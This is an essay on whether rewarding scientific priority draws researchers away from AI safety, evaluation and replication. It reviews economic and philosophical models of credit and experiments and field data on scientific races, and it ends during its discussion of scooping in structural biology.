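# Does rewarding scientists for being first draw talent away from AI safety, evaluation and replication?

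## What the priority rule is and what it is said to do to AI research

The priority rule is the norm in science that whoever publishes a finding first gets most or all of the credit for it. Credit is recognition from other researchers through citations, prizes and papers in prestigious venues, and universities and funders reward it with jobs, promotions and grants. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a paper on automated research, describes credit as "the currency the whole system runs on". Because only one person or team can be first, the rule has long caused disputes. Newton and Leibniz disputed who invented calculus, and three centuries later Luc Montagnier and Robert Gallo disputed who discovered HIV, in a conflict that drew in governments.

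According to one argument, the rule does particular harm in artificial intelligence by drawing talented people into capability research (work to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply) and away from safety research, evaluation and replication. If that is right, the field will keep building stronger systems while too few people check whether those systems are safe and whether the published claims about them are true.

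### Merton's account

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of the rule in 1957. He asked why otherwise dignified and reserved people fight so hard over who discovered something first, a puzzle that the philosophers Rubin and Schneider (2021) retell in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*. He found his answer in the norms of science. Scientists regard a discovery as the property of the person who made it, but everyone else is free to use it, so the owner keeps only other people's acknowledgment that the discovery was theirs. Property rights in science "become whittled down to just this one", in a line of Merton's that the economist Stein (2024) quotes in *Incentives in Science*. A rival who claims the discovery is trying to take the only thing the discoverer has, which is why the anger makes sense. Merton later collected 264 cases in which several people had made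 the same discovery.

The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), divides the rule into two parts. Scientists are rewarded only for what they achieve, regardless of effort or talent, and only the first discovery of a fact or procedure counts as an achievement. Read strictly, this means a team that finishes a week late gets nothing. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, writes that runners-up get "very little or nothing". In Romero's account of the modern system, the reward is mainly prestige and secondarily money, and it comes as prizes, promotions and discoveries named after the scientist. Romero adds that since the twentieth century scientists have claimed priority through peer-reviewed papers, which bring more prestige if they appear in better journals and are cited more.

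No authority enforces the priority rule. Scientists settle priority by custom, whereas patent offices have written guidelines for deciding who owns an invention, according to *Point of View*, an essay on discovery in the life sciences. One result is that credit goes to whoever other researchers believe was first. Rubin and Schneider's best example is the checkerboard model of how neighborhoods become segregated, which social scientists know as the Schelling model. James Sakoda had published a more general version, which originated in a dissertation he wrote twenty years earlier, in the same journal one issue before Thomas Schelling published his. Nobody cheated, but Schelling got the credit after writing a book that reached a much wider audience.

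The physics blog post *Lack of Recognition Is a Symptom, Not a Cause* (2024) comes close to concluding that priority matters less than influence. It notes that Erik the Red may have reached the New World first, yet historians name the exchange of plants and animals after Columbus. This makes it harder to blame the priority rule for a given effect, because some of what looks like a reward for being first is a reward for changing what other people do, and it would survive if the rule disappeared.

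### Why science pays in credit

*The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (David, 2003) traces the practice of rewarding researchers for being first to the nature of ideas as goods. One person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else, and it is hard to keep others away from an idea once someone has put it to use. Economists call goods with these properties public goods, and competitive markets are bad at paying for them. Ideas are also hard to sell because a sensible buyer wants to inspect an idea before paying for it, and a buyer who has inspected it already has much of it.

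Patents deal with this by granting a temporary monopoly, which restricts who may use the idea. Open science leaves the idea free for all to use and rewards the discoverer another way. An employer can check that a scientist turns up at the lab, but can hardly tell from attendance whether the work is productive. So, in David's account, the scientist gets a fixed salary, often for teaching, plus a variable reward that depends on results. The variable reward is credit for being first, which scientists can get only by publishing. Publishing has the useful side effect of sharing the finding with everyone else.

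David compares research with mining. A mine owner pays about as much for the second miner's ton of coal as for the first miner's, since it burns just as well. But nobody wants to pay as much for a second paper that repeats the first one exactly. David grants that the repeat has some social value, because it helps others judge whether the original claim is reliable. The reward system has no obvious way to compensate scientists for that.

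### How machine learning researchers claim a first

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, moves too fast for the journal system that Romero describes. Its researchers usually claim priority with a preprint, a paper they post on a public server such as arXiv without waiting for peer review. The server records the date, which people cite in disputes over who was first.

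The conference paper comes some months later and carries more prestige. Large annual conferences serve the role in AI that journals serve in other fields, and they select for novelty. The *Call For Papers 2026* for NeurIPS, one of the largest, invites submissions presenting "new and original research".

Researchers can also claim to be the first to reach a score by topping a leaderboard, a public table that ranks AI systems by their score on a shared test. Leaderboards suit capability results because a gain in capability usually produces a higher score, while a failed replication does not. *Position* (2026), a paper presented at the ICML conference, argues that machine learning researchers should design experiments to rule out competing explanations and worry less about maximizing performance on a fixed leaderboard.

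None of these dates establishes who was first. In 2023 ICML gave one of its Outstanding Paper awards to Defazio and Mishchenko for a training method that needs no hand-set learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). Francesco Orabona replied that the core contribution was already eight years old. This account comes from *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for conferences to set up a track for refutations. Orabona is a co-author, so it gives one side of the dispute. Still, an award committee can evidently credit work as being first without anyone having established that it was.

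### Safety research, evaluation and replication

Safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing harm, including making them behave as intended. Its boundaries are a matter of choice. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research, defines it as research on ensuring that AI systems "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This definition includes robustness, explainability and bias, but excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. It clearly covers the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model misread them. They argued that models misread such inputs because they rely on patterns that help predict the right answer but that people don't notice.

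Evaluation means measuring what an AI system can do or tends to do, and it includes building and auditing the tests. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 high-profile publications in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and reward. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Agarwal's team concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements that earlier papers had claimed.

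Replication means repeating a study, with new data or a new run, to see whether its result holds. In building engineering, for example, earlier work had reported that cohort models, which group similar people together, improved predictions of whether someone wants a room warmer or cooler. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) found no support for that improvement.

These categories overlap. ETO counts the testing and evaluation of AI systems in deployment as safety research, so a single paper can belong to both the safety and evaluation categories. Replication is one kind of verification work, which includes any work that checks whether an existing claim is true, such as audits, proof checking and re-evaluation. The study by Agarwal and colleagues is also verification work, even though it did not repeat any single experiment.

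The most important difference for the argument about priority is that a safety finding, a new test, or an audit that exposes an undocumented problem can be a first, but a replication cannot, because by definition it follows earlier work and, if it succeeds, confirms someone else's discovery. Ilyas and colleagues could claim a new explanation, and Agarwal and colleagues could claim a new conclusion about a whole field.

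Romero points out that a failed replication should in theory earn the replicator credit for being the first to prove the original experimenter wrong, especially if that experimenter is famous. In practice, a failed replication is hard to turn into a strong paper. Under standard statistics, failing to find an effect does not show that the effect is absent, so the replicator has to argue separately that it is, and statisticians disagree about how to do that.

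The priority rule directly discourages replication. It doesn't by itself discourage safety research or evaluation, so blaming it for a shortage of either requires a further premise.

### The claim in four steps

The argument that the priority rule starves these fields of talent runs together several claims, which could be true or false independently:

1. Being first earns much more credit than being second.
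2. Safety research, evaluation and replication earn less credit than capability results.
3. Researchers choose what to work on by the credit they expect from it.
4. As a result, fewer people do these kinds of work than the work needs.

To establish the claim about being first, researchers have to compare how pairs of teams fared after reaching the same result at about the same time. The extra credit the first team gets over the second is called the priority premium. On Strevens's strict statement of the priority rule, a scooped team (one that another team has beaten to publication) should get nothing. In structural biology, Stein and a colleague found that the scooped team still collected nearly half of the citations. If the premium in machine learning turned out to be small, the argument that the priority rule draws talent away from safety would fail, even if safety researchers were scarce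 and badly rewarded.

Supporting the claim about lower credit requires comparing papers of similar quality and giving a reason to think that priority causes the gap. For replication, the reason is that a replication can't be first. For safety and evaluation, there are competing explanations. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) draws on an older result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that when an employer rewards the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers neglect the part that isn't. Benchmark scores are easy to measure, unlike a reduced chance of some future accident. Audience size could also explain the gap, since a paper written for a small community collects fewer citations than one written for a large community, whoever was first.

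Reviewers don't reliably reward novelty either. The same paper cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. Researchers usually race to be first on problems that everyone already recognizes as important. A safety researcher with an unfamiliar question may lose out because the work is too new.

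It is harder to show that researchers choose work by expected credit, because jobs offer credit along with other benefits. Pay, computing power, access to models, the number of posts available and commercial competition between AI companies could also explain their choices. Stein cites a study of biology postdocs with several job offers, which suggested that they would accept about 20% less pay for more scientific freedom, including the freedom to publish. They might do so for the sake of credit, but curiosity could also explain the result.

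Schaeffer and colleagues give a more direct example. A researcher discovered that a paper proposing a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard one. He said publicly that the research community would not value a paper on the error, and he documented it only on Twitter. This is only one case, but he had already done the checking, and the expected lack of credit stopped him only from writing it up. If that is common, counts of published papers will understate how much verification work is done.

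Expected credit can also draw researchers toward safety. In a crowded field, many rivals compete to be first to each result, so a researcher who wants credit has a reason to move to a less crowded one. If safety research is short of people, it may therefore be a good place to be first.

The last claim uses the word "starve", which implies a shortage. A shortage is the difference between the number of researchers a field needs and the number it has, and a headcount gives only the second. One possible test is whether moving one more person from capability research into checking would add more value than it removed. For replication, the answer depends largely on how often published findings are wrong. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* argues that replication would deserve low priority if most reported discoveries were true, but that a replication may be worth more than another original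 claim where false findings are common. Romero reports that in one large attempt to repeat published psychology findings, only around 39% held up. A field with that record needs many more replicators than one in which 90% of findings hold up.

Safety research has no comparable error rate for judging whether too few people work on it. How many would be enough depends on how much harm AI systems could do and how far one more researcher would reduce it, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether the current number is too low. Evidence could show, without settling that dispute, whether more people would do this work if credit depended less on being first, with pay and everything else unchanged. If more would, rewarding priority reduces the number of safety researchers, but that doesn't establish that there are too few.

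## Models of how credit divides researchers between discovering and checking

Philosophers first modeled scientific credit to study how researchers divide themselves among approaches to a hard question, rather than between discovering and checking. A community does better if it tries several approaches, but nobody assigns people to them, and each researcher seems to have every reason to pick the most promising one. The resulting models favor the priority rule. They also include an assumption that leaves a replicator with nothing useful to do, and much of the later argument is about what happens when that assumption is dropped.

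### How the race for a prize spreads people out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build tinker-toy models and guess. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays. If they all care only about finding the answer, they all choose X-rays, and the community fails if only model-building can find the structure.

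Kitcher gives each method a return function, pᵢ(n), which is the chance that method i produces the answer when n people work on it. The function is zero when nobody works on the method, rises with each new person, and levels off at a ceiling pᵢ, the method's chance of success with unlimited labor. In the simpler of his two versions,

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ),

where k measures how quickly a method responds to extra people. To keep the algebra short, he assumes that the two methods never both succeed. If N chemists put n of their number on method 1, their chance of success is p₁(n) + p₂(N − n), which is highest when

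n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, with p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1. The community has the best chance of finding the structure, 79.5%, when 53 chemists work on X-rays and 47 on models. If all 100 choose X-rays, the chance is 50%.

Now suppose the chemists are vain and want only the prize for solving the molecule. Everyone on the winning method has an equal chance of the prize, so a chemist's own chance is the method's chance divided by the number of people on it. A chemist on method 1 gains by switching when

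p₂(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > p₁(n) / n.

Each researcher who joins method 1 shrinks the right-hand side, so once enough people work on X-rays, some start to leave for models. If the methods respond quickly to labor, the movement stops when about n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂) researchers are on method 1. With the numbers above, 63 end up on X-rays and 37 on models, and the community's chance of success is 79.2%, very close to the maximum possible.

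Credit doesn't always divide researchers well between methods. In Kitcher's second version, a method makes little progress until a critical mass of people work on it. A large community can then get stuck with everyone on method 1, because one person who switched would achieve too little to make it worthwhile. His remedy is a lab director who can move a whole group of students at once. Any kind of checking that takes a team could be neglected for the same reason, since the first person to try it alone would have little to show for it.

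### When winner-takes-all is efficient

Kitcher's chemists compete for a single prize, but he doesn't ask whether a second prize would improve matters. Strevens does, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. Two research programs pursue the same discovery and succeed with probabilities s₁ and s₂, which depend on how many people each one has. If the successes are independent, society gets the discovery with probability

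s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂.

The last term is there because society gains only once when both programs succeed. Under the priority rule, program 1 collects the credit if it succeeds alone, or if both succeed and it gets there first. Writing w₁ for its chance of being first when both succeed, its chance of collecting is

s₁(1 − s₂) + s₁s₂w₁.

Add the matching expression for program 2. One of the two must be first, so w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the total comes to s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂ again. Society hands out exactly as much credit, on average, as it receives in discoveries. (When Rubin and Schneider restate the model, they write program 1's chance as s₁ + s₁s₂w₁, which counts some double successes twice and can exceed one.)

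If society instead rewarded every program that succeeded, its rewards would total s₁ + s₂, of which s₁s₂ would go to repeats. Researchers would still spread out across programs, but more of them join the stronger one when only the first success is rewarded, and according to Strevens that brings the community closer to the best split. Strevens also assumes that members of a winning program share its prestige according to what each contributed.

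Strevens states that the efficiency result holds where any success after the first brings society little extra benefit. That is reasonable for two labs racing to find the same molecule, but a replication is a deliberate second success. The model gives replication zero value from the start, so the result can't show that the priority rule produces the right amount of it. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) discusses other ways the rule can go wrong.

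### Romero's objection and Kitcher's answer

Romero disputes the condition Strevens calls "winner-contributes-all", arguing that the first team contributes everything only if its finding would replicate. If the finding is false, the winner gets credit for an error, and a second team that repeated the experiment would contribute a great deal.

Romero derives two vices from this. The first is that the priority rule rewards findings whether or not they replicate. A researcher gets priority by publishing, and peer reviewers check the controls, sample size and analysis but don't repeat the study. At best, these checks give them grounds to expect that a repeat would succeed. In the late 2000s, scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research, in some cases with the original researchers supervising, and succeeded with 11% of them.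 The papers that failed had been cited about as often as those that held up.

The rule's second vice is that it discourages people from repeating other people's work. Romero's example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, which reported that people remembered words better if they practiced them after the memory test. The paper covered nine experiments with over 1,000 participants and appeared in a leading social psychology journal. Three labs jointly tried to repeat the result and failed. The same journal rejected their paper because it did not publish direct replications, and a second journal rejected it for the same reason. According to Romero, direct replications make up less than 1% of published findings in the social sciences, and in psychology the original team usually runs them.

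Kitcher argued in his 1993 book *The Advancement of Science* that overturning a famous result is itself a first, so the credit for it should attract replicators to the findings that most need checking. Romero replies that failed replications are too hard to publish for this to work.

A little algebra shows where they differ. Let r be the chance that the original finding holds up. Let F be the credit for overturning it, measured against the credit for an ordinary new paper, and let g be the chance that a failed replication gets published where it counts. If a successful replication earns nothing, a credit-seeker who could do either in the same time will replicate only when

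(1 − r) × g × F > 1.

Kitcher argues that F, the credit for overturning a finding, can be large, while Romero argues that g, the chance that a failed replication is published well, is small. In the large replication project Romero cites, 39% of psychology findings held up (r = 0.39). At that rate, if one failed replication in four is published well, overturning a finding has to earn about 6.6 times the credit of an ordinary paper for replication to be equally rewarding. Overturning a celebrated result might earn that much, but most published results are not celebrated, and for those Kitcher's incentive hardly exists. Replicators in this calculation also get credit only when a finding fails to replicate, which is an awkward incentive for people whose job is to find out whether a claim is true.

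### Can researchers see where the crowd is?

Researchers leave a crowded program only if they know it is crowded. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, point out that the Kitcher and Strevens models assume every researcher knows how many others work on each project and what its true chance of success would be with any number of researchers. They doubt that these chances exist as objective facts. Chemists working from the phlogiston theory (the old idea that burning releases a substance) were never going to explain chemical reactions, so their true chance of success was zero, and any figure between zero and one can only be somebody's estimate.

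Muldoon and Weisberg tested both assumptions by simulation. In the first test, 500 simulated researchers chose between an easier and a harder project with equal payoffs. When every researcher could see all the others' choices, the results matched Strevens's, and the best division of the 500 put most of them on the harder project. Muldoon and Weisberg then reduced the distance over which researchers could see one another's choices from about 24 units, which was a full view. At 12 units most researchers chose the easier project, and below 7 units none chose the harder one. Someone who can see only a few of the people on a project overestimates what one more person would add to it.

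In the second test, researchers could see everyone but disagreed about how hard the projects were. This did less damage, misplacing 1% to 7% of the 500 researchers, or nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. Each researcher's reward was proportional to how much they raised their project's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule would make the misallocation worse because it already pushes researchers toward the favorite.

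Replicators may know less about each other's work than the simulated researchers do. Discoverers can read rivals' preprints, but people who rerun a study and get the published answer often leave no public record, so others can't tell whether a popular result has been checked ten times or never.

Rubin and Schneider dispute a different assumption in the model, that credit automatically goes to whoever finishes first. In their simulation, none of the 100 scientists is biased or less able than the others. Two of them make the same discovery at the same time, and news of it travels through a network of contacts. Each of the other scientists credits whichever discoverer they hear about first, and a discoverer who wins over two-thirds of the community gets the prestige. Scientists who joined earlier have more contacts, so they win more often. When the community included a group that had historically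 been kept small, members of the established group won 42.3% of their contests against members of the newer group and lost 16.7%, with the rest tied.

In Rubin and Schneider's model, new scientists choose between two programs based on where people like them have recently received credit. The first program's success rate is n/(n + 10) and the second's is m/(m + 50), where n and m are the numbers of scientists in each. For 100 scientists, the best split is 70 in the first program and 30 in the second. The community starts at this split but quickly drifts away from it, even when scientists have little preference for contacts from their own group.

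Competition for credit could push some AI researchers toward checking as well as away from it. Newcomers who expect to lose out on credit in a fashionable area have a reason to avoid it, and Rubin and Schneider suggest that they may choose programs with fewer well-connected rivals. Some of them could end up in neglected kinds of work, including checking.

### Sixty researchers

All these models concern rival routes to a single discovery. Kitcher notes that people must also divide themselves among fields, where retraining is an obstacle, but leaves that problem for later. Discovering and checking are more like two fields than two routes. A simple example is enough to show when credit sends too few people into checking.

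Sixty researchers each choose one of the two. The community gives out 100 units of credit for discovery and 20 for checking, and within each line of work people share the credit equally. They move until neither side pays better. With n discoverers and m checkers, that happens when

100 / n = 20 / m,

which gives 50 discoverers and 10 checkers, each with 2 units of credit.

Whether 10 checkers are too few depends on what the work is worth to everyone else. Suppose the value of n discoverers is 100 ln n and the value of m checkers is 50 ln m. The logarithm means that each extra person helps a little less than the one before. The philosopher Patrick Suppes used the same kind of curve in *Rational Allocation of Resources to Scientific Research* and called it "idealized but not wholly unrealistic". The total is highest when the last person added to each side is worth the same:

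100 / n = 50 / m,

which gives 40 discoverers and 20 checkers. At the split that credit produces, an eleventh checker would add about 4.8 units of value, and the community would lose only about 2.0 by taking that person away from discovery.

Now double the credit for checking from 20 to 40. The split becomes about 43 to 17, and most of the loss disappears.

| Credit for checking (discovery stays at 100) | Discoverers | Checkers | Credit per person | Total social value |
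|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 2.0 | 506.3 |
| 40 | 43 | 17 | 2.3 | 517.8 |
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 2.5 | 518.7 |

If discovery earns 100 units of credit and has a value weight of 100, while checking earns C units and has a weight of V, credit draws 60 × C/(100 + C) of the 60 researchers into checking, and the community would like 60 × V/(100 + V). Checking has too few people exactly when C is less than V, so it can earn half as much credit as discovery and still attract enough people if it is also half as valuable. In a field where V was only 10, the original 10 checkers would be too many.

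The priority rule affects the split mainly by keeping C, the credit for confirming findings, low. How unequally discoverers share their credit matters much less. If one discoverer takes all 100 units and the other 49 get nothing, each has a one-in-fifty chance of 100 units, which is still worth 2 units on average. Researchers who care about average credit would therefore still split 50 to 10 between discovering and checking.

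If researchers dislike risk, steeper rewards for discovery push them toward checking. Suppose they value credit at its square root, so that 100 units feels only ten times as good as one. If discovery is winner-takes-all and checkers still share their credit evenly, the two sides balance at 15 discoverers and 45 checkers. The real effect should be smaller, because a fixed salary cushions the losers. Still, winner-takes-all credit gives cautious people a reason to stay out of discovery, so priority draws people away from checking only if its other effects outweigh this one.

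Pay can shift researchers between discovery and checking just as credit can. If the credit pool for checking returns to 20 and each discovery job comes with extra pay that its holder values at 1 unit of credit, 53 researchers work on discovery and 7 on checking. A checking pool of about 13 with no pay gap would produce the same split, so we can't tell from headcounts alone whether pay or credit caused it.

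The example is heavily simplified. It assumes that researchers are equally able, can switch sides freely, and care only about credit (and, in the last variation, pay). It also fixes the pools of credit, so each person who joins a side reduces the share of everyone already there. If new discoverers brought in new credit, as may happen in a field growing as fast as AI, people would have less reason to leave discovery. The logarithm makes having no checkers infinitely bad, which guarantees that the best split includes some. Finally, the value of checking in the example doesn't depend on how reliable the discoveries are. In reality it must, and the race to be first may itself make discoveries less reliable.

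### Racing and the size of samples

In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021), Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan simulated a population of scientists who compete to publish first. The scientists differ in how many observations they collect before publishing. In each round, a scientist takes up a question, collects their usual number of observations, tests for an effect and publishes the result. A larger sample has more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real effect, but it takes longer to collect, and a rival may publish first. A scooped scientist earns less. The next generation tends to copy the habits of those who earned the most, and the process repeats.

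Over many generations in the model, sample sizes shrink, though no scientist decides to do sloppy work. Scientists with small samples finish first more often and collect more of the full rewards, so their habits spread. More intense competition strengthens this effect. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein also modeled how racing affects quality, in the first chapter of Stein's *Essays on the Economics of Science and Innovation* (2021).

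Two changes slowed the decline. The first was adding set-up time to each study, for example by requiring scientists to register their plans in advance. Suppose collecting one observation takes a day. A scientist who stops at 50 observations finishes two studies in the time a rival needs for one study of 100. If every study also needs 100 days of preparation, the times become 150 and 200 days, and the hasty scientist finishes only four studies for the rival's three. The second change was scoop protection, which in the model means a larger payoff for results that come second. Collecting more data is then less risky, because a scientist who takes longer and gets beaten still earns something. Tiokhin nevertheless called scoop protection "no panacea", as Biocompare reported in *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*.

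To the modelers' surprise, giving greater rewards to studies that found no effect made research worse, as Tiokhin explains in a commentary on the paper, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* In the model, a publication earns the same reward whatever the study's power. Small studies use few resources and often find no effect, so when such results are well rewarded, the best strategy is to run many small studies. Likewise, if journals started to reward failed replications well without setting a minimum sample size, they would get many that showed very little.

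Tiokhin's commentary also quotes a reviewer who found the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The reviewer has a point, since samples will get smaller if large ones take longer and speed is rewarded while quality isn't. The model's scientists also don't choose between discovering and checking, so it bears on the sixty researchers only indirectly. Hasty discoverers make more mistakes, which makes each checker more valuable. A split that suited a careful field could therefore leave a hurried one short of checkers, even if the credit for checking stayed the same.

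### What a replication achieves

McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, studied how much replication helps by modeling a population of hypotheses as labs tested new ones and retested old ones. In the model, replication gradually separated true hypotheses from false ones, but whatever made the original studies unreliable made the replications unreliable too.

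Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. If studies detect 80% of true effects and wrongly report an effect for 5% of false hypotheses, the first round yields 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64% of the positive findings are true. If all 125 positive findings are retested with the same error rates, 64 true ones and about 2 false ones pass again. One round of checking therefore raises the share of true findings from 64% to about 97%.

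Now suppose the field is sloppy, and studies detect 40% of true effects and report an effect for 20% of false hypotheses. The first round yields 40 true positives and 180 false ones, so only 18% of the findings are true. If all 220 findings are then replicated just as sloppily, 16 true ones and 36 false ones pass. Only 31% of those are true, so readers still can't trust a finding that passed.

At the other extreme, if 900 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true and the studies are good, over 99% of the positive findings are true before anyone checks them, so replicating them would waste researchers' time.

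McElreath and Smaldino concluded that the false-positive rate and the share of hypotheses that are true at the start matter more for reliability than anything else in the model. That complicates the case for more checkers, because getting discoverers to work carefully and choose better hypotheses may provide some of the same benefit with less effort. In the example of the sixty researchers, this would lower V instead of raising C.

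### Rewards for what is easy to measure

These models don't explain why a community would undervalue work in which someone can be first. The most useful model for that is Holmström and Milgrom's, from 1991, in which rewards for the measurable parts of a job draw effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores takes time away from encouraging curiosity. The model implies that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary, or to give the two kinds of duty to different people.

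In AI research, the same mechanism shifts effort toward benchmark scores and away from safety work and from checking whether a paper's comparisons were fair. This would happen even if the second team to reach a score got as much credit as the first, so abolishing the priority rule would not stop it.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* models checking by peer reviewers. Authors choose between writing papers designed to get accepted and writing more exploratory ones. Reviewers choose between judging papers by signals that take little effort to check and reading carefully. An author's gain from writing for acceptance is α + βy, where y is the share of reviews that rely on these signals. A reviewer's gain from relying on them is γ + κx, where x is the share of authors who write for acceptance. When α and γ are negative but β and κ are large enough, the game has two stable outcomes. In one, authors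 explore and reviewers read carefully, and in the other neither group does.

If α = −2 and β = 5, authors gain from writing for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews rely on cheap signals. If γ = −3 and κ = 5, reviewers gain from relying on cheap signals once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance. A community above both thresholds moves to the bad outcome, where no single author or reviewer gains by changing their behavior. If it is above only one threshold, the outcome depends on its exact starting point and on whether authors or reviewers adjust faster.

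These numbers are illustrative, and the paper presents its model as a warning, not a forecast for any particular conference. The model has no race to be first. Authors in it want acceptance and reviewers want to save time, yet careful checking can still collapse. A shortage of verification work is therefore weak evidence against the priority rule until somebody has ruled out explanations like this one.

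### Predictions for replication, evaluation and safety

In these models, the priority rule directly cuts the credit for confirming a result, however useful the confirmation is to other researchers. The calculation with F and g also implies that people should replicate famous results more than obscure ones, and that failed replications should earn more credit than successful ones. Where errors are common, as in the psychology and cancer research that Romero describes, replication very likely earns less credit than it is worth.

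The priority rule should affect evaluation as a whole less than it affects replication, because some evaluation work counts as discovery. A new benchmark earns credit for being first, and that credit is easy to count because everyone who uses the benchmark cites it. Auditing someone else's benchmark, or rerunning a published comparison with a properly tuned baseline, is closer to replication, although a surprising result can count as a discovery. The models therefore predict plenty of new benchmarks and too few people checking whether they work.

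The priority rule alone does not imply that safety, as a topic, will be short of researchers, because safety researchers can also be first to a result. If few people are competing for those results, the crowding effect that moved Kitcher's chemists should draw credit-seekers in. A shortage would need another cause that keeps credit for safety questions low relative to their value, such as a small audience or results that are hard to measure.

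The two explanations imply different responses to reform. If journals and conferences rewarded second-place results nearly as much as first-place ones, more people should replicate and audit, while the number working on safety should hardly change. If they instead gave more recognition to safety results and kept the priority rule, safety work should grow and replication should stay the same.

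## Experiments and field data on racing to be first

In the simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, samples shrank because the modelers had made small samples advantageous. Two years earlier, Leonid Tiokhin had tested on students whether people behave that way. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, reduce research to deciding how much evidence to collect before giving an answer. Their study is a registered report, so the journal accepted the design and the planned analysis before they ran the main experiment, and they couldn't pick a more flattering analysis after seeing the results.

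### A guessing game against a rival

The player sees a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and has to say which color is more common. Clicking a tile reveals its color, and the player can reveal at most one tile per second. A correct answer earns a point, worth 15 cents, and a wrong one loses a point. Then the next grid appears. A player who has revealed seven tiles, six of them yellow, can keep clicking or answer yellow, which would be correct about 88% of the time.

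Some players worked alone for 20 minutes. Others raced against the recorded game of one earlier solo player. If that rival had already answered a grid correctly, the slower player scored zero on it, right or wrong. Tiokhin and Derex worked out what this does to the rewards. If the player is right with probability p and the rival with probability q, answering first earns on average

2p − 1 points,

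and answering second earns

(1 − q)(2p − 1) points.

Suppose the rival is right 90% of the time. A player who looks quickly, answers first and is right 80% of the time earns 0.6 points per grid, while one who takes longer, answers second and is right 95% of the time earns 0.09.

In another version of the game, players had to solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so they could get ahead by doing the arithmetic faster as well as by looking at less evidence. Earlier experiments had found that competition speeds people up on tasks like this.

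The final sample was 260 students at Arizona State University. In the version without arithmetic, competing players turned over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than solo players (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0) and were about 7 percentage points less likely to answer correctly. In the arithmetic version, they turned over 3.1 fewer tiles, with the same loss of accuracy, and didn't solve the problems any faster. Tiokhin and his co-author suspect that players found it less tiring to turn over fewer tiles than to do the arithmetic faster, though the arithmetic may also have been too easy to show a difference in speed. Competing players didn't seem to earn less per minute, even though they answered less accurately.

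In the game, a player who comes second to a correct rival earns nothing, which is the strictest version of the priority rule. But a player loses as much for a wrong answer as they earn for a right one, while a scientist who publishes a false finding often faces no penalty for years. Players also couldn't skip a grid on which they expected to lose, whereas a scientist who sees a crowded problem can work on something else. The argument that rewards for being first draw talent away from AI safety depends on that choice.

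### How a protein archive records races

Real races between scientists are hard to study because scooped teams often abandon their projects, leaving no publication record. In many fields, two papers on the same question also use such different methods that neither makes the other redundant.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided both problems by studying structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most of them use X-ray crystallography, which involves growing crystals of a protein, firing X-rays at them, and building a model that fits the resulting pattern. Journals require them to upload the finished structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records the upload date but keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper does. It also groups proteins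 by how much of their amino-acid sequence they share.

If a team uploads a structure while a rival's version is still hidden, it must have finished without seeing the rival's work. Hill and Stein counted each such case as a race if the two proteins were at least 50% alike in sequence, and treated the team whose structure became public first as the winner. They excluded pairs of structures that came out less than two weeks apart. This left 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

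In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on an enzyme complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure in March 2013, a week before Leiden did, and the structure became public in June, two months before Leiden's. The two models were almost identical. Irvine's paper, published in *Science*, received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's, published in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, received 39.

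The citation penalty for losing a race doesn't seem to arise mostly because winners are better scientists. Adjusting for all the team characteristics recorded in the archive and publication records lowered the estimated penalty only from 24.5% to 20.8%. Winning teams did come from top-50 universities somewhat more often (28% against 22%), and their track records predicted about 6% more citations, but the winners' and losers' structures were about equally good.

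### What second place costs

Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations over five years than the winning papers, which averaged 29 citations. The winner received 56% of the pair's combined citations. Losing teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all, from a base of 88%. They were also 20% less likely to get into a top-ten journal and 24% less likely to produce one of the year's most cited papers. This penalty is real but much smaller than under a strict priority rule, which would give losing teams no credit.

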